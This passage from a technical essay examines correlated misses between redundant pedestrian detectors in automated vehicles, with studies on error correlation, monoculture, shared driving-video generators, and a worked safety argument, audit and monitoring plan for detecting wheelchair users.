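Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and to sort tiny photographs into ten classes. The correlation between the two networks' errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs when both learned from the same images, and 0.58 and 0.65 when they learned from separate images. Changing the starting weights or adding a layer to one network barely changed the correlation. The networks trained on separate images were also less accurate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing data.

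Even the lower correlations remove much of the benefit of a second network. The letter networks trained on separate images were each wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of images, but with a correlation of 0.58, both would be wrong on about 6.5%.

The networks were more likely to share errors when both were confident. The correlation was 1.0 for the letters on which they were jointly most certain, even with separate training images, and about 0.27 for those on which they were least certain. Mislabelled test images may explain part of this, since they count as errors for both networks. Still, a second channel's confidence may add little assurance that a confident first channel is correct.

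The researchers also penalised shared errors during training. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3 but lowered average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. In the experiment closest to using separate sensors, five networks viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles, and the average correlation was about 0.25.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) studies detectors on street scenes from the CARLA simulator. "N-version" means that several detectors, or one detector with several camera views, process the same scene. Its coverage score is 1 minus the average share of objects that every version gets wrong.

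| Versions | Coverage |
|---|---|
| One detector, YOLOv8n | 0.806 |
| YOLOv8n with five camera views | 0.903 |
| Five different detectors, one camera view | 0.956 |
| Two detectors from the YOLO family | 0.845–0.855 |
| FCOS and SSD, two unrelated detectors | 0.929 |

Combining unrelated detectors covered more errors than combining related ones. Gottschalk and colleagues may have seen no benefit from a different design because they changed only one layer.

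The coverage score is an upper limit, because no voting rule can recover an object that every version gets wrong. The combined systems performed much worse than their coverage suggests. When a box from any detector counted, five detectors raised mean AP from 0.522 to 0.563, while five camera views lowered it to 0.387. Coverage also counts false detections as objects, and a false detection from only one version counts as covered. Adding a detector with many false detections can therefore raise the score without finding any more people.

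Results from conventional software suggest that diversity helps, but less than independence would. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which adding a second, separately written program made failures 10 to 100 times rarer on average. For channels that each fail once in 1,000 cases, those gains correspond to correlations of about 0.1 and 0.01 between their failures. One explanation is that separate teams make similar mistakes on the hardest parts of a problem. If so, some correlation would remain even between two detectors that shared no data.

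A backup sensor can fail in the area it is meant to cover. One test vehicle, a converted golf cart, relied on lidar to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In a test room, the lidar failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly. This problem did not appear in the fully virtual tests.

None of these studies trained detectors on clips from a driving generator, so they don't show how much a shared generator raises the correlation between detectors' misses. A developer could measure this by training three detectors on different real recordings, adding clips from the same generator for two of them and from an unrelated generator for the third. If, over several training runs, the first two detectors' misses on real images correlate more strongly with each other than with the third's, the shared generator is the likely cause. With 1,000 real wheelchair users in the test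 images, the 95% range for a correlation near zero is about plus or minus 0.06, which is precise enough to detect a large effect but not to prove independence.

### When separate companies miss the same people

When companies' automated vehicles share a failure, the same people are at risk from every fleet. This does not remove a backup, because a pedestrian usually encounters one automated vehicle at a time. If ten fleets each miss 1% of wheelchair users, the average risk is the same whether they miss the same people or different ones. But if they all miss people in one kind of powered chair, those people are in danger every time they encounter one of these vehicles. Comparing the companies' miss rates won't reveal the problem, because all ten rates are similar.

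In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. They prove that two employers can make worse hires overall by sharing a ranking of candidates, even if that ranking is more accurate than either employer's own judgement. The proof depends on the employers competing for the same candidates, so it does not apply to vehicles that encounter the same pedestrians.

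*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) provides a measure that does carry over. It is the rate at which all systems fail the same person, divided by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For two channels with equal miss rates, this ratio is 1 + r(1 − p)/p, which gives 101 in the earlier example.

One study used credit and census records to train models for different tasks, on either the same people's records or separate samples. Sharing records usually made the models fail the same people more often, although average error rates were nearly identical. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by group could miss people whom every system fails.

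Sharing a large pretrained model did not have the same effect. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model, CLIP. Among the CLIP-based models, those that kept CLIP's weights fixed failed on the same people more often than those that adjusted them. The researchers suggest that CLIP's broad training kept the models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs, which were training data for all the models.

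A world foundation model could have a similar benefit. Companies that all train on one small public driving dataset might have more failures in common than companies that also train on varied clips from a shared generator. This probably depends on what the generator adds and leaves out.

Broad data doesn't help with cases it omits. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses several models that learn from the same sample. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, 1,000 independent examples have a 37% chance of including nobody from it. Every model may then fail on that group. Retraining on the same sample with new random settings doesn't help, but 4,600 independent examples would cut the chance to 1%. Extra clips from a generator that never produces the group don't count towards that number, because they aren't independent examples from the population.

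### The benefit of fixing a flaw once

When companies share a generator, more people can also look for its faults. Suppose ten companies use separate generators, each with one serious flaw, and each company has a 20% chance of finding its own before release. On average, eight flaws go undetected. If all ten instead share a generator with one flaw, search independently and report what they find, the chance that nobody finds the flaw is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

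The advantage depends on companies sharing their findings. If they don't, an average of eight still release a detector with the flaw. The advantage also disappears if they all use the same test set, because they are then repeating one search. If the flaw goes undetected, it affects the same people in all ten fleets.

After the supplier corrects the generator, each company still has to replace the affected clips, retrain, test, and update the vehicles already on the road. The supplier therefore needs a way to notify everyone using a faulty version, including those who downloaded it anonymously.

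### A weak argument and a repaired one

Suppose a company that wants to run driverless shuttles in a city centre must argue that the shuttles detect wheelchair users. In the table, "miss" means that a channel did not report a person while the shuttle could still stop in time.

| Part | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector finds wheelchair users in the city centre | By day, in the mapped zone, at up to 20 km/h, camera and lidar together miss fewer than 2% of wheelchair users, and a safety driver is on board |
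| Training evidence | The training set has 50,000 generated wheelchair users | The company has audited which kinds of wheelchair user generator version 4 draws |
| Test evidence | The camera misses 1% of wheelchair users in generated clips | Tests include 600 real wheelchair users, recorded and labelled without the generator |
| Backup | The lidar also misses 1%, so both miss 1 in 10,000 | Both channels missed the same six people out of 600 |
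| Changes | None considered | Any new generator, detector or sensor version reopens the argument |

The weak version of the safety argument uses training images as evidence that the detector works. It also relies on test clips that may share the training set's gaps, and multiplies two miss rates without showing that the misses are independent.

The repaired version measures joint misses directly. These are the results for the 600 people:

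| | Lidar detected | Lidar missed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detected | 540 | 24 |
| Camera missed | 30 | 6 |

The camera missed 6% of people and the lidar missed 5%. If the misses were independent, both channels would have missed about two of the 600 people, but they both missed six. The correlation between their misses is about 0.14. With six joint misses in 600, the company can be 95% confident that the true joint miss rate is below about 2%.

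This result supports a much narrower claim than the company wanted. A miss rate of up to one wheelchair user in 50 is far too high for a shuttle with nobody ready to brake. Showing a rate below 0.1% would require testing with about 3,000 different wheelchair users and finding no joint misses. Simulated encounters could reduce that number only if paired real trials showed that the simulations predict real results.

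The repaired argument still depends on assumptions. For each one, the company should decide in advance which observation would defeat it:

| Assumption | Supporting evidence | Observation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle runs the detector that the company tested | Version records for the detector and every training clip | A clip from another generator version in the training set, or a detector retrained after the test |
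| The generator's undisclosed training data did not leave a gap that matters here | Supplier's answers, an audit of the output, and real tests of each kind of wheelchair | A kind of wheelchair used locally that is absent from both the generated clips and the real tests |
| The test is independent of the generator | Human labels and recordings chosen without the detector | A labelling or search tool that learned from the generator's output |
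| The 600 results are independent of each other | A different person in each recording | The same few volunteers in many recordings |
| The lidar is a useful backup to the camera | The count of joint misses, and separate training data for each channel | A new test in which joint misses are too frequent to support the 2% limit |

If one of these observations occurs, the company should suspend the affected part of the claim until it has new evidence. For example, if it discovered that the camera and lidar detectors learned from the same generated scenes, it would lose its reason to expect the lidar to help with kinds of wheelchair that the test did not include. The measured count of six joint misses would still be valid.

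### Supplier disclosure and the coverage audit

The company should ask the generator's supplier for the exact version, its autoencoder and base model, the sources of its training video, and known omissions. The contract should also require the supplier to report flaws found later.

NVIDIA discloses more than many suppliers and is releasing Cosmos 3's models, training scripts, deployment tools and datasets. The company building the shuttle should check whether those datasets include everything the model learned from. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* reports that the training data included 400 million "real and synthetic" videos. That total doesn't show how many videos include wheelchair users, or which generators or renderers made the synthetic ones.

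When disclosure is incomplete, the company can audit the output instead. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OMNIDRIVE*, recommend "a dedicated coverage and bias audit" for any deployed system that uses data from their driving generator, OmniDrive. Although their own detection scores were good, they also warn that improved scores do not replace real-world testing. A detector trained only on OmniDrive's clips reached a mean AP of 36.8 on real nuScenes images, compared with 34.7 for one trained on real data, but neither average measures how many wheelchair users the detector finds.

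For the shuttle, the coverage part of the audit would count generated wheelchair users by type of chair, direction of travel and lighting. The bias part would use twin detectors to compare miss rates for wheelchair users and other pedestrians. Suppose the audit finds 1,940 manual wheelchairs, 60 powered ones and no handcycles. The company would then need staged recordings of handcycles, and probably more of powered chairs, before it could include either in the claim.

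The audit can also have common-mode failures. OmniDrive uses one AI agent to plan each scene, another to draw its layout and a third to check that the camera views agree. All three run on the same vision-language model, so the planner and the checker could both miss a kind of object that the model does not recognise. If ten companies rely on one audit by the supplier, they all inherit its omissions. Each company should add checks for its own area and have people review a sample.

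### Version changes

A safety argument that names only "Cosmos 3" does not identify the generator precisely enough. *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported a smaller version of Cosmos 3 in July. By October, NVIDIA's range included Cosmos 3.5 (Briski, 2026, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*). *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced more Cosmos 3 models in November.

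An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still break cases that used to work. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classifies internet traffic, using twice as much data. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test cases, the network got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. They warn that a retrained camera network could stop detecting objects that the lidar misses.

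Suppose the shuttle company retrains its camera detector on clips from generator version 5. On the same 600 people, camera misses fall from 36 to 24, but joint misses rise from 6 to 9. This raises the upper limit for joint misses to about 2.6%, so the 2% claim no longer holds. The company should therefore compare results person by person after each update and examine everyone whom the system used to detect but now misses. It should also confirm any improvement on new recordings.

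### Monitoring and restricting operation

Once the shuttles are running, disagreements between camera and lidar are an easy source of new test cases, but people missed by both channels leave no disagreement to record. A standard shortcut estimates the number of joint misses by multiplying the numbers of people missed by only one channel and dividing by the number detected by both. In the original test, this gives 24 × 30 / 540, or about 1.3 people, while the true number was six. The estimate assumes that the two channels miss people independently.

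The company therefore needs information that does not depend on either detector. Safety drivers can record every time they brake for someone the system missed, and members of the public can report near misses. Reviewers can also label randomly selected recordings of raw sensor data.

An alarm threshold set in advance prevents the company from explaining away each case. If reviewers find 200 wheelchair users a month and the true joint miss rate is 1%, they should expect about two joint misses a month. Six or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of months, so that count could trigger a pause. Even a single joint miss should trigger a review if it involves a type of wheelchair absent from the test.

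Where evidence is missing, the company can restrict when, where and how fast the shuttle operates. Lower speed gives the detectors more time. A vehicle that starts braking after half a second and slows by 5 metres per second every second needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but only 6 metres from 20 km/h. People at that shorter distance look larger in the image, but the company still has to measure how often the detectors miss them.

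A restriction works only if the shuttle can detect when it applies. The company can therefore limit operation to daytime and the mapped zone, but it cannot exclude handcycles that the detectors don't recognise. Until the company has tested the detectors on real handcycles, it has to keep the safety driver and the low speed limit wherever handcyclists might appear.
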